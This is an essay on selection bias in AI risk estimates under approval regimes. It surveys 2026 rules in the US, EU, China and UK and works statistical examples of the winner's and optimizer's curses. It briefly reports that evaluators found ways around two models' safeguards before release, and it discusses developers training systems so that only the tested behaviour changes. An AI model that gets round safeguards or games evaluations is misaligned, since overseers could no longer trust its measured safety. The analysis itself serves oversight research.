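# Selection bias in risk estimates when regulators approve AI systems

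## How AI systems come to be approved on their developers' evidence

A regulator that approves AI systems when their estimated risk is low will tend to approve systems that are riskier than estimated. Suppose ten developers each apply to release a new system, and the regulator rejects any system whose yearly chance of causing a serious accident is above a fixed limit. All ten report a figure below it. The developers produced these figures themselves, from tests they designed and ran, and each wants to sell its system. Some of the figures are low because the system is safe, and others because the tests missed something. The two cases look the same in the applications, so the regulator has to decide how much to trust the figures.

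Rules like these make up an approval regime, in which a developer may release a product only after an authority has accepted evidence about it. The main evidence is the risk estimate, the developer's stated probability or level of harm from the system, given in numbers or in words such as "very low".

Every risk estimate contains some error, which can be noise or bias. Noise is as likely to make an estimate too high as too low, as when a tester happens to draw an easy or a hard sample of questions to put to a chatbot. Bias pushes estimates in one direction on average across all the systems assessed, approved or not. For example, if every developer's tests omit the same class of attack, every system will look safer than it is. AI developers have to contend with both. According to *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026), an overview by an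 American advocacy group, assessors still struggle to build evaluations that reliably measure what they want to measure, and outside assessment could reduce the conflicts of interest in purely internal reviews. Rough (2026) adds in *AI safety*, a briefing for the British parliament, that experts disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are.

Suppose that thirty developers estimate the risk of their systems, that all the errors are noise, and that only the ten systems with estimates below the limit are approved. The errors roughly cancel across all thirty estimates. But a system whose true risk is slightly above the limit is approved only if noise pushes its estimate below the limit, so the ten approved systems include a disproportionate share of underestimates. The selection effect is the average underestimate among approved systems that arises because approval depends on a low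 estimate. Statisticians class it as a form of selection bias, but it does not require bias in the sense given above. It will occur even if all thirty developers are honest and their tests are well balanced.

An approved system may turn out riskier than its developer stated because of chance error, but also because of the developer's choices. Without stating anything false, a company can pick the tests on which its system does well, train the system until it passes them, or hold back an application when the figures look bad. A company may also deliberately understate the risk when it knows its real estimate is above the limit. All of these lead to more accidents among approved systems than the estimates implied, but they need different remedies. Punishing developers does not reduce chance error, and a statistical correction designed for chance error will be too small if developers learn of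 it and lower their figures to match.

### Who decides on release in December 2026

Few frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models) need a regulator's approval before release. Most are released under some mixture of disclosure and self-approval. Under disclosure, a developer must publish evidence or give it to officials, but doesn't need anyone's consent to release the system. Under self-approval, the developer compares its own risk estimate with a threshold and releases the system if the estimate passes. The two often go together because a law that requires a company to publish its threshold usually leaves the company to apply it.

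| Rules | Who decides on release | What the developer supplies | What authorities can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices above the lowest risk class | Food and Drug Administration | Its own studies and documentation | Refuse before release |
| Driverless cars in California | Department of Motor Vehicles | Its own test results and a certificate of safety | Refuse, suspend or revoke a permit |
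| Public generative AI services in China | Cyberspace Administration of China | A security self-assessment | Withhold registration |
| EU: most high-risk AI systems | The developer | Its own conformity assessment | Order withdrawal after release |
| EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer | Risk assessments and incident reports | Evaluate, restrict, recall, fine |
| California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | The developer | A published safety framework and incident reports | Fine breaches of these duties |
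| US Executive Order 14409 | The developer | Early access for the government, voluntarily | No licensing power under the order |
| United Kingdom, frontier models | The developer | Early access for a public institute, voluntarily | No statutory power made for the purpose |

Even where an authority makes the decision, it relies mostly on evidence from the applicant. Manufacturers of software for reading medical scans design and pay for the studies that the Food and Drug Administration reviews. A company that wants to deploy driverless cars in California must certify that it is satisfied, based on its own tests, that the cars are safe for public roads.

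China comes closest to requiring approval for general-purpose models. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, it must be on the regulator's register before launch. A national standards committee issued technical requirements for the assessment in February 2024. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions, draws at least 1,000 at random, and needs acceptable answers to 90 percent of them. Even if it draws 1,000 questions that fairly represent what users ask, chance can change the result. A service that would answer only 89 percent of users' questions acceptably will pass about one time in six, and one that would answer 91 percent acceptably will fail about one time in eight. The questions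 may also be unrepresentative, because the company wrote them. The 31 risks on the committee's list range from breaches of "core socialist values" to discrimination and infringements of privacy, so being on the register is weak evidence about, say, a model's usefulness to someone building a weapon.

### Disclosure in the American states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, by contrast, does not let state officials refuse a release because they doubt the developer's risk estimate or think the estimated risk is too high. The law covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose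 such a risk. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this design as a way to produce evidence while the technology moves too fast for firm rules. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law leaves them to design their risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain powers to check their claims. The argument is reasonable for a legislature that does not yet know where to set a limit, but for now the developer both writes the risk estimate and acts on it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Illinois also requires outside audits.

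### Voluntary access and improvised powers in Washington

Federal officials see some models before the public does. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, obtained agreements to evaluate models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Executive Order 14409 followed in June. Under its text in the Federal Register, developers may give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The same section may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes voluntary oversight without licensing.

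It is harder to establish how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. Forlini (2026) reported in August that only companies choosing to take part would learn the details of the framework officials use to vet models, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished on September 10. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. If he is right, the United States has an approval regime, but outsiders cannot see its limit or the evidence it requires, so they cannot work out how strongly it selects for low estimates. The White House accord of September 2026 includes a promise of outside audits, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes it as leaving companies to police themselves.

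Officials have also shown that they can halt a model after release. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two new Anthropic models, and the company shut off access for everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks. The company described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the concern. The department withdrew the restriction on June 30 (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The episode probably gives developers a reason to cooperate with voluntary testing, but it was not an approval decision, because the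 models were already on sale and no authority had first accepted or rejected a risk estimate for them.

### The European Union's mixture

The EU's AI Act combines several of these arrangements. For most systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, the developer carries out the conformity assessment. The developer checks its own documentation and quality controls against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and puts the system on the market. National authorities can intervene afterwards. Some biometric systems need an outside certifier, as do many products that contain AI, including medical devices, under the rules for those products. The high-risk duties phase in over several years.

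The Act regulates general-purpose models separately. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't need any authority's consent before release, but since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict or recall it, and fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under the code of practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply, a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, and sends a report to the Commission.

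### What Britain lacks

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models before release, but it has no legal power to compel companies to share them and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a release if the institute found a serious risk that the model would help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that AI should be regulated at the point of use, and referred to powers in sectoral laws (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes those laws as patchy, with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them.

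The two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department later restricted illustrate the difficulty. In a House of Lords exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch and that Anthropic released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both. The release may not have been a mistake, since a company may fix a flaw or have good grounds to think it minor, but Anthropic alone made that judgement.

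The most detailed list of what is missing comes from a House of Commons committee, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18. The committee found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and that the institute "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation, it wrote, does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when public and company assessments differ. Of the ten gaps it names, six are parts that the regulator of the ten developers would need:

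- definitions of acceptable harm, without which there is no limit for an estimate to fall below;
- statutory access to models;
- safety evidence before release;
- independent verification, without which the estimate stands as the developer wrote it;
- a power to restrict or halt deployment;
- mandatory incident reports, from which officials could later learn how far the estimates were off.

On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham put four principles to a parliamentary committee. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) provides the transcript. The principles include transparency about risks and independent experts who check whether developers manage those risks. None of the four would require developers to get consent before release.

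### Selection without a regulator

The same selection effect occurs when a company, rather than a regulator, applies the risk limit. Suppose a company assesses thirty models or versions over several years and releases those whose estimated risk falls below the threshold in its own framework. Because the estimates contain noise, a model is more likely to pass if its risk is underestimated, so the released models are on average riskier than the company believes.

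The size of the selection effect depends on how much the risk estimate influences the release decision. If a company would release every model regardless of its test results, the errors in the released models' estimates are no worse than average, so there is no selection effect, but the threshold protects nobody. When a company does withhold models because of their estimates, the threshold offers protection, but the risk estimates for the models it releases will tend to be too low.

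When a company approves its own models, it can also keep failed versions private. A regulator at least sees the applications it turns down, but a company can change a version that fails its internal threshold and test it again until it passes. The release report that SB 53 requires covers the released model, so a reader who sees the risk described there as "very low" cannot tell whether that was the company's only estimate or the lowest of several.

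## Why approved systems are riskier than estimated even when developers are honest

The selection effect among honest developers has the same cause as a problem oil companies had in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of what is for sale.

### From oil auctions to approval

In 1971 Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had earned so little. Their company had won everything it bid on in one sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, according to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*. The engineers reasoned that a tract is worth about the same to every company, but nobody knows in advance how much oil it holds. Each company's experts make an estimate, and the highest bid tends to come from the company with the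 highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winner's is probably too high. *On Competitive Bidding* later put this winner's curse into a formal model, which supported the engineers' hypothesis and extended it to more general conditions.

The evidence from oil lease sales fits the theory but doesn't quite prove it. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reports that in a 1969 sale in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Economists who followed 1,223 Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969 found that 62 percent were dry and only 22 percent were profitable. Another group made different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices and concluded that the companies had made money, although 12 of 18 frequent bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

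A classroom experiment that Thaler describes isolates the effect better. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students guessed $5.13 on average, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The winners overpaid even though the class had guessed too low, so estimates that lean cautious do not necessarily protect against selection.

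Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that a decision maker with no rivals has the same problem when choosing the best-looking of several options. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate contains noise with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the estimates fall within 1 of the truth. On average, the best-looking option will look 0.85 better than it is, or 1.54 better if there are ten options. The effect is smaller when the options really differ, because the option that looks best is then more often the one that is best. If the three are worth −1, 0 and 1, the chosen one looks 0.54 better than it is on average. The original paper gave this figure as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

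Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that holds for any noise distribution. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's, which averages zero because nobody picked that option for its estimate. The choice may still be sensible, but as the statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* explains, it is a mistake to expect the chosen option to be as good as it looked.

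A regulator usually accepts every applicant that meets its standard rather than picking the best one. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes the overvaluation that arises whenever someone accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimate passes a threshold. Marks calls this the most general of the three curses. It requires neither rival bidders nor a choice among options.

Approved systems can be riskier than estimated even when there is only one applicant. Suppose a system has a true yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the regulator's limit, and its developer's tests are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. Noise will push the estimate below the limit about 16 percent of the time, and in those cases the estimate will be about 33 times too low on average. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same result for an AI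 system that rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite only if it scores better on a test.

### How large the effect is

Now suppose that 1,000 developers apply to a regulator whose limit on the yearly chance of a serious accident is 1 in 10,000. Risks vary by many powers of ten, so it is convenient to work with their base-10 logarithms, in which 1 in 1,000 becomes −3 and 1 in 10,000 becomes −4. The example uses these quantities:

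- θ is a system's true risk. It follows a bell curve with mean μ = −3 and standard deviation τ = 1, so a typical applicant has a risk of 1 in 1,000, and about two thirds lie within a factor of ten of that.
- s is the developer's estimate, which equals θ plus noise. The noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ = 1, so an estimate is typically off by a factor of ten.
- c is the limit, −4. The regulator approves every system with s below c.

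The estimates vary more than the true risks because noise adds to the spread. Their standard deviation is √(τ² + σ²). Measured in units of that spread, the limit lies at

a = (c − μ) / √(τ² + σ²)

from the average estimate. The share of applicants that the regulator approves is Φ(a), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a. Writing φ(a) for the height of the curve at that point, the approved estimates lie on average √(τ² + σ²) × φ(a)/Φ(a) below the average for all applicants. Part of that distance is real safety and part is noise, and the noise accounts for a fraction σ²/(τ² + σ²) of it. Multiplying the distance by the fraction gives

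expected underestimate = σ²/√(τ² + σ²) × φ(a)/Φ(a).

In the example, √(τ² + σ²) is 1.41 and a is −0.71, so Φ(a) is 0.24 and φ(a) is 0.31. This gives an expected underestimate of 0.92. Because the underestimate is in base-10 logarithms, the true risk of an approved system is typically about 8 times its estimate (10^0.92).

The regulator approves 240 of the 1,000 systems. Their typical (geometric mean) estimated risk is 1 in 68,000, but their typical true risk is 1 in 8,200. About 132 of them, or 55 percent, exceed the limit. The regulator also refuses 51 of the 159 systems whose true risk is within the limit. Estimates for all 760 refused systems are typically about twice the true risk.

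The regulator's screening is still useful. If it approved every system, 841 systems above the limit would be on the market instead of 132. But the risk estimates for approved systems are a poor guide to how safe those systems are.

The example assumes that σ = τ, which implies that two independent assessments of the same systems would correlate at 0.5. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees' scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.59, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, according to Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*. Judging papers is a different task from estimating accident risk, but the comparison suggests that the example's noise is not extreme for expert judgement.

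### Why the average risk is worse than the typical risk

An applicant whose estimate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has a typical true risk of about 1 in 3,200, because half of the distance between its estimate and the average applicant is noise. Its expected risk, which determines how many accidents to expect, is much higher, at about 1 in 840, because a few large underestimates account for most of it. If nine systems each have a risk of 1 in 10,000 and a tenth has a risk of 1 in 100, their average risk is about 1 in 900, almost all of it from the tenth.

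The 240 approved systems together are also riskier than estimated. The regulator would expect one serious accident among them about every 135 years from the sum of their estimated risks, but their true risks add up to one about every seven years. The total risk is therefore about 19 times the estimate, although the typical system is only 8 times as risky as estimated.

### What happens when the limit is stricter

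A stricter limit makes the risk estimates for approved systems less accurate but the systems themselves safer. The following table varies only the limit in the example.

| Limit on estimated risk | Share approved | Typical estimate among approved | Typical true risk among approved | True risk as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 5 | 95% | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 1,200 | 1.2 |
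| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 3,700 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 24% | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 8,200 | 8.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8% | 1 in 440,000 | 1 in 21,000 | 21 |

With a risk limit of about 1 in 5, the regulator approves almost every model, much like the company that releases every model regardless of its test results. The gap between estimates and outcomes is then small because the regulator rejects few models, so a small gap doesn't prove that a regime works.

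When the regulator tightens its limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the typical true risk of approved systems falls by a factor of only about 2.5. Their estimated risks fall further, because a very low estimate is more likely to be partly due to luck. About 82 percent of approved systems now exceed the new limit. But the share with a true risk above 1 in 10,000 falls from 55 to 34 percent, so the public is better off even though the estimates are more misleading.

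A similar pattern occurs in scientific journals, which prefer findings that pass a threshold of statistical significance. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved that this preference makes published effect sizes too large on average, and that the exaggeration grows with the noise in the study and the strictness of the threshold. They warn that tightening the threshold, which has been proposed as a way to make science more reliable, could therefore make the exaggeration worse. Their warning is about the accuracy of the published figures, but a regulator also cares about which systems it approves. A stricter limit improves that selection, at least when the noise follows a bell curve.

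### What happens when the estimates are noisier

More accurate tests reduce the selection effect at any limit. If the typical error in the example were a factor of about 3 (σ = 0.5) instead of 10, the approved systems would typically be twice as risky as estimated, down from 8 times. If it were a factor of 100 (σ = 2), they would typically be about 94 times as risky as estimated.

Hu and Tang measured the same relationship in working AI systems. They had language models write several new versions of an instruction and keep the best one if it beat the original on a small test. They then checked the kept version on 600 other questions. When the test had 16 questions, the first version that a model kept had improved by 9.1 percentage points less than the test indicated. The shortfall was 3.2 points with 64 questions and 0.1 with 256. Their statistical model had implied 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3 points,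 which is close on average, but it missed by several points on some individual tasks. As in the approval example, the instructions passed partly because they happened to suit the test questions.

A regulator that applies one limit to every developer's raw estimates can favour developers who test poorly. Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants test thoroughly (σ = 0.5) and half test poorly (σ = 2), while the true risks in the two groups are the same. The regulator approves about 93 of the thoroughly tested systems and 164 of the poorly tested ones.

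| | Thoroughly tested | Poorly tested |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of 500 | 93 | 164 |
| Typical estimate among approved | 1 in 41,000 | 1 in 290,000 |
| Typical true risk among approved | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 3,100 |

Among the approved systems, the poorly tested ones look seven times safer than the well-tested ones but are about six times riskier. Arbuzov describes this as the over-admission of a noisier group and lists it among the known effects of a fixed threshold. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Goodness estimate biaser*, makes a similar point about choosing the best of several plans. If ten plans have precise estimates and ten have noisy ones, the plan with the highest estimate will tend to be one with a noisy estimate.

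Poor testing helps systems that would fail an accurate test and harms those that would pass one. A system with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 has a 2 percent chance of approval if its developer tests thoroughly and a 31 percent chance if the developer tests poorly. For a system with a true risk of 1 in 100,000, the chances are 98 and 69 percent. If most applicants were well within the limit, the poorly tested group would get fewer approvals than the thoroughly tested one. The least-tested systems gain most when the limit is strict, which is also when the regulator most needs accurate estimates.

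Errors that all developers share have a different effect. Suppose every developer relies on the same flawed test, which makes every risk estimate ten times too low. A regulator that approved only the ten systems with the lowest estimates would still choose the same ten, because the ranking would not change. But a regulator with a fixed risk limit would approve half of the applicants instead of 24 percent. Arbuzov's comparison of rankings with fixed limits shows the same contrast, and approval regimes normally use fixed limits.

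### When a few assessments fail badly

So far the noise has followed a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Real assessments may sometimes fail completely, for example when a software fault stops a test from recording dangerous behaviour. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve or similar distribution.

Heavy-tailed errors can undo the benefit of a strict limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied accepting only options whose measured value, the sum of true value and error, exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, an extreme measurement almost always comes from an extreme error, so as the threshold rises toward infinity, the accepted options end up no better on average than the whole pool. If the errors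 have light tails and true value has no upper bound, the accepted options keep getting better, because an extreme measurement comes at least partly from real quality.

A regulator would notice the problem well before that limit. Suppose 95 percent of assessments have the usual noise, while the other 5 percent fail and are typically wrong by a factor of 100,000 in either direction. This mixture behaves like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range of limits a regulator might set, although it is not strictly heavy-tailed.

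| Limit on estimated risk | Share of approved systems whose assessment failed | Typical true risk among approved | Typical true risk if no assessments failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 8,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 19% | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 46% | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 83% | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 160,000 |

Tightening the limit on estimated risk makes approved systems safer until the limit reaches about 1 in 100,000. Beyond that, it makes them riskier, because few sound assessments produce such low estimates and failed assessments account for a growing share of approvals. Systems approved under a limit of 1 in 10 million are riskier than those approved under a limit of 1 in 10,000.

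Researchers do not yet know how heavy the tails are in AI risk assessment. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs that score an AI's answers during training, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. But those programs rate the quality of text, so their scores give little evidence of how often a safety assessment fails. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that errors probably depend on true values in practice. This could matter a great deal for risk estimates, since the assessments of the most dangerous systems might also be the most likely to fail.

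Work on catastrophic risks from physics experiments reaches a similar conclusion about very low estimates. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that when a stated probability is tiny, the reliability of the argument behind it matters especially. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this idea to the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. It suggests that such an assessment has something like a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and concludes that this chance mostly determines the upper bound on the risk.

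A flawed assessment doesn't mean that a disaster will happen, so the overall risk also depends on how risky the system is when its assessment is flawed. Suppose a developer states a risk of 1 in a billion, but the assessment has a 1 percent chance of being worthless, in which case the system has the typical applicant's risk of 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then at least 1 percent of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the stated figure. Further testing of the same kind would barely change this. The regulator would learn more by finding out how often such assessments fail.

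### Could a Bayesian regulator avoid the problem?

A serious objection to this argument is that selection cannot mislead a regulator that reasons correctly from the evidence, because such a regulator never takes an estimate at face value. Using Bayesian statistics, it starts with a prior, a distribution describing how risky applicants generally are, and combines it with each estimate, giving less weight to noisier estimates.

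The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that such a regulator needs no further correction for selection. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, quotes his reason that Bayesian conclusions "are already fully conditioned on the data". Yekutieli gives an example with the same structure as the approval case. The ability of high-school students follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their observed performance adds noise of the same size. A college admits everyone who scores above 0. If an admitted student scored 1, a professor should predict that the student's ability is 0.5, halfway between the score and the average for all high-school students. The professor would make the same prediction if the college admitted everyone, because the score already contains all the relevant information about the student.

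In the running example, the method moves each estimate halfway towards −3. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 3,200, and a system needs an estimate of 1 in 100,000 for its corrected figure to reach the limit. A regulator that applied the limit to corrected figures would approve 8 percent of applicants. Their typical true risk would be 1 in 21,000, just as the corrected figures imply, so the selection effect would be gone. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of adjustment and call it "disciplined skepticism".

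The objection is right in principle, but the regulator has to know the average true risk, the spread of true risks and the size of the errors. Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker is supposed to get these distributions, and for a new kind of AI system there may be no good answer. Mistakes in them bring part of the selection effect back:

- If the regulator believes that the typical applicant has a risk of 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000, its corrected figures for approved systems will be about 3 times too low.
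- If it gets the average right but believes that the noise is half its real size on the logarithmic scale, they will be about 4 times too low.

Even a regulator that knows little would be mistaken to adopt a vague prior, which treats all levels of risk as about equally plausible. Under a vague prior, the corrected estimate is almost the same as the original, so the regulator would in effect be accepting estimates at face value. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, explain that a prior has more influence on the conclusions when there is selection, and that using one meant to express ignorance amounts to assuming that little correction is necessary.

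Yekutieli simulated 100,000 true values with noisy measurements and selected the 932 most striking measurements. He then calculated a range for each that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. The ranges contained the true value in 95 percent of the selected cases when he used the correct prior, but in only 65 percent when he used a flat prior. The flat prior's ranges were right in 95 percent of all 100,000 cases, so a check on the whole set would not have revealed the problem.

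A regulator could underestimate the risk of approved systems if it trusted developers' estimates because their tests had been accurate on systems in general. Researchers have made a similar mistake when evaluating policies. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers that used a statistical model to choose a policy and then reported how much it would improve results. In 53 of them, the evaluation method was open to the winner's curse. Many of the papers defended their results on the grounds that the model was accurate, stable or well calibrated. To test that defence, Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities under conditions where no policy could do better than random assignment. The usual method still reported employment gains of around 60 percent.

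The regulator could try to learn the missing quantities from experience, but it mostly sees outcomes for the systems it has approved. *Naive calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2026) analyses a decision maker who adjusts every new estimate by the average error in the estimates for past projects. The record contains only projects that looked good enough to carry out, so the decision maker concludes that the estimates are biased even when they are not. The adjustment makes the decision maker choosier, and this stricter selection increases the apparent bias. The adjustment eventually stabilises at a level that makes the decision maker too cautious.

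In the running example, a regulator that followed this rule would end up requiring an estimate of about 1 in 360,000, whereas a fully informed Bayesian would require 1 in 100,000. The regulator would approve fewer than 4 percent of applicants instead of 8 percent. The record of approved systems contains useful information about the errors, but a regulator that averages it without accounting for its own past decisions will reject systems it should have approved.

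## How testing, training and the choice to apply change what regulators see

In the running example, each developer tests its system once and files the result, whatever it is. Before the regulator sees anything, real developers can test again, train the system until it scores better, or decide not to apply.

### Filing the lowest of several estimates

Suppose a developer tests its system three times, with independent noise each time, and files the lowest estimate. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest is on average 0.85σ too low. In the running example, where σ corresponds to a factor of ten, the filed estimate will typically be too low by a factor of 7. With ten tests, it will be 1.54σ too low on average, or a factor of 35. The figures are the same if the developer builds several equally risky versions, tests each once, and applies with the version that has the lowest estimate.

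This understatement affects every application, including those the regulator refuses, because the developer's selective filing turns random error in the test results into bias. The regulator adds to this bias when it selects which applications to approve, as the following table shows for 1,000 developers who all run the same number of tests.

| Tests per developer | Systems approved | Of these, above the limit | Typical true risk among approved | True risk as a multiple of the estimate |
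|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 132 | 1 in 8,200 | 8 |
| 3 | 448 | 297 | 1 in 5,100 | 17 |
| 10 | 677 | 518 | 1 in 2,900 | 49 |

Every row uses the same limit, but it keeps out fewer dangerous systems as the number of tests increases. A system with ten times the permitted risk has a 16 percent chance of passing with one test, 40 percent with three and 82 percent with ten.

Extra tests would help the regulator if developers filed all the results. The average of ten independent tests is typically off by a factor of 2, compared with 10 for a single test. If the regulator applied its limit to such averages, the systems it approved would typically be only 1.4 times as risky as estimated. But it can require this average only if it knows about every test. A simpler remedy is to require a fresh test of the version the developer has chosen, because the luck that made that version look best will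 not affect the new result. Neither remedy corrects a flaw that all the tests share.

Choosing among versions can also make the product safer, though the regulator still gets a misleading figure. Suppose the true risks of a developer's ten versions vary as much as the noise in their risk estimates. The version with the lowest estimate will then typically be 12 times safer than the developer's average version but look 150 times safer.

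### Private tests on a chatbot leaderboard

One measured example of this practice concerns chatbot quality rather than safety. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that some companies privately tested many versions there and published only their preferred version's score. Between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard.

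The researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, without telling the site's operators, to see how much scores could differ by chance alone. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the scores of the identical copies lay within each other's margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but noise alone can raise a developer's published score when it publishes its best result.

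Estimates of the gain differ. The researchers' simulation put it at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objected that such figures depend on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily, and its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The margins of error on the identical copies, about 20 points either way, suggest a gain between these estimates. They imply a standard error of about 10 points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would at first score about 20 points too high, enough to pass several competitors.

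LMArena also pointed out that users keep voting after a model is on the leaderboard, so the bias shrinks toward zero. It said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. These votes serve as the fresh test described above, and the site collects them with almost no extra work. A risk estimate in an application isn't corrected this way unless somebody tests the system again.

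### Choosing who assesses the system

A developer that can choose its evaluator can get the same advantage without repeating a test. If it can have three firms with independent errors assess a system and then file only one of their reports, the filed estimate will again be about 7 times too low.

Even a developer that commissions only one report can benefit if it knows which evaluation firm is lenient. Suppose one firm's estimates are typically three times too low, another's are right on average, and a third's are typically three times too high. The firms as a group have no bias, but if all 1,000 developers hire the first one, the regulator will approve about 362 systems instead of 240. The regulator would miss this problem if it checked the firms' average accuracy without weighting each firm by how many applicants hire it.

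The choice of country has a similar effect. If three national regulators independently assess a system with a risk of 1 in 1,000, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of them approves it. This matters most when approval in one country allows the product to be sold in others, or when people can use it online from anywhere. Regulators could limit the effect by telling each other about refusals, since an approval after two refusals is much weaker evidence of safety than an approval at the first attempt.

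### Training that improves the measurement

A developer whose system does badly on a test will usually train it further. The training may make the system safer, or it may change only the behaviour that the test measures. For example, The Decoder reported that Meta acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 optimized for a chatbot leaderboard, and that the version without that tuning ranked much lower.

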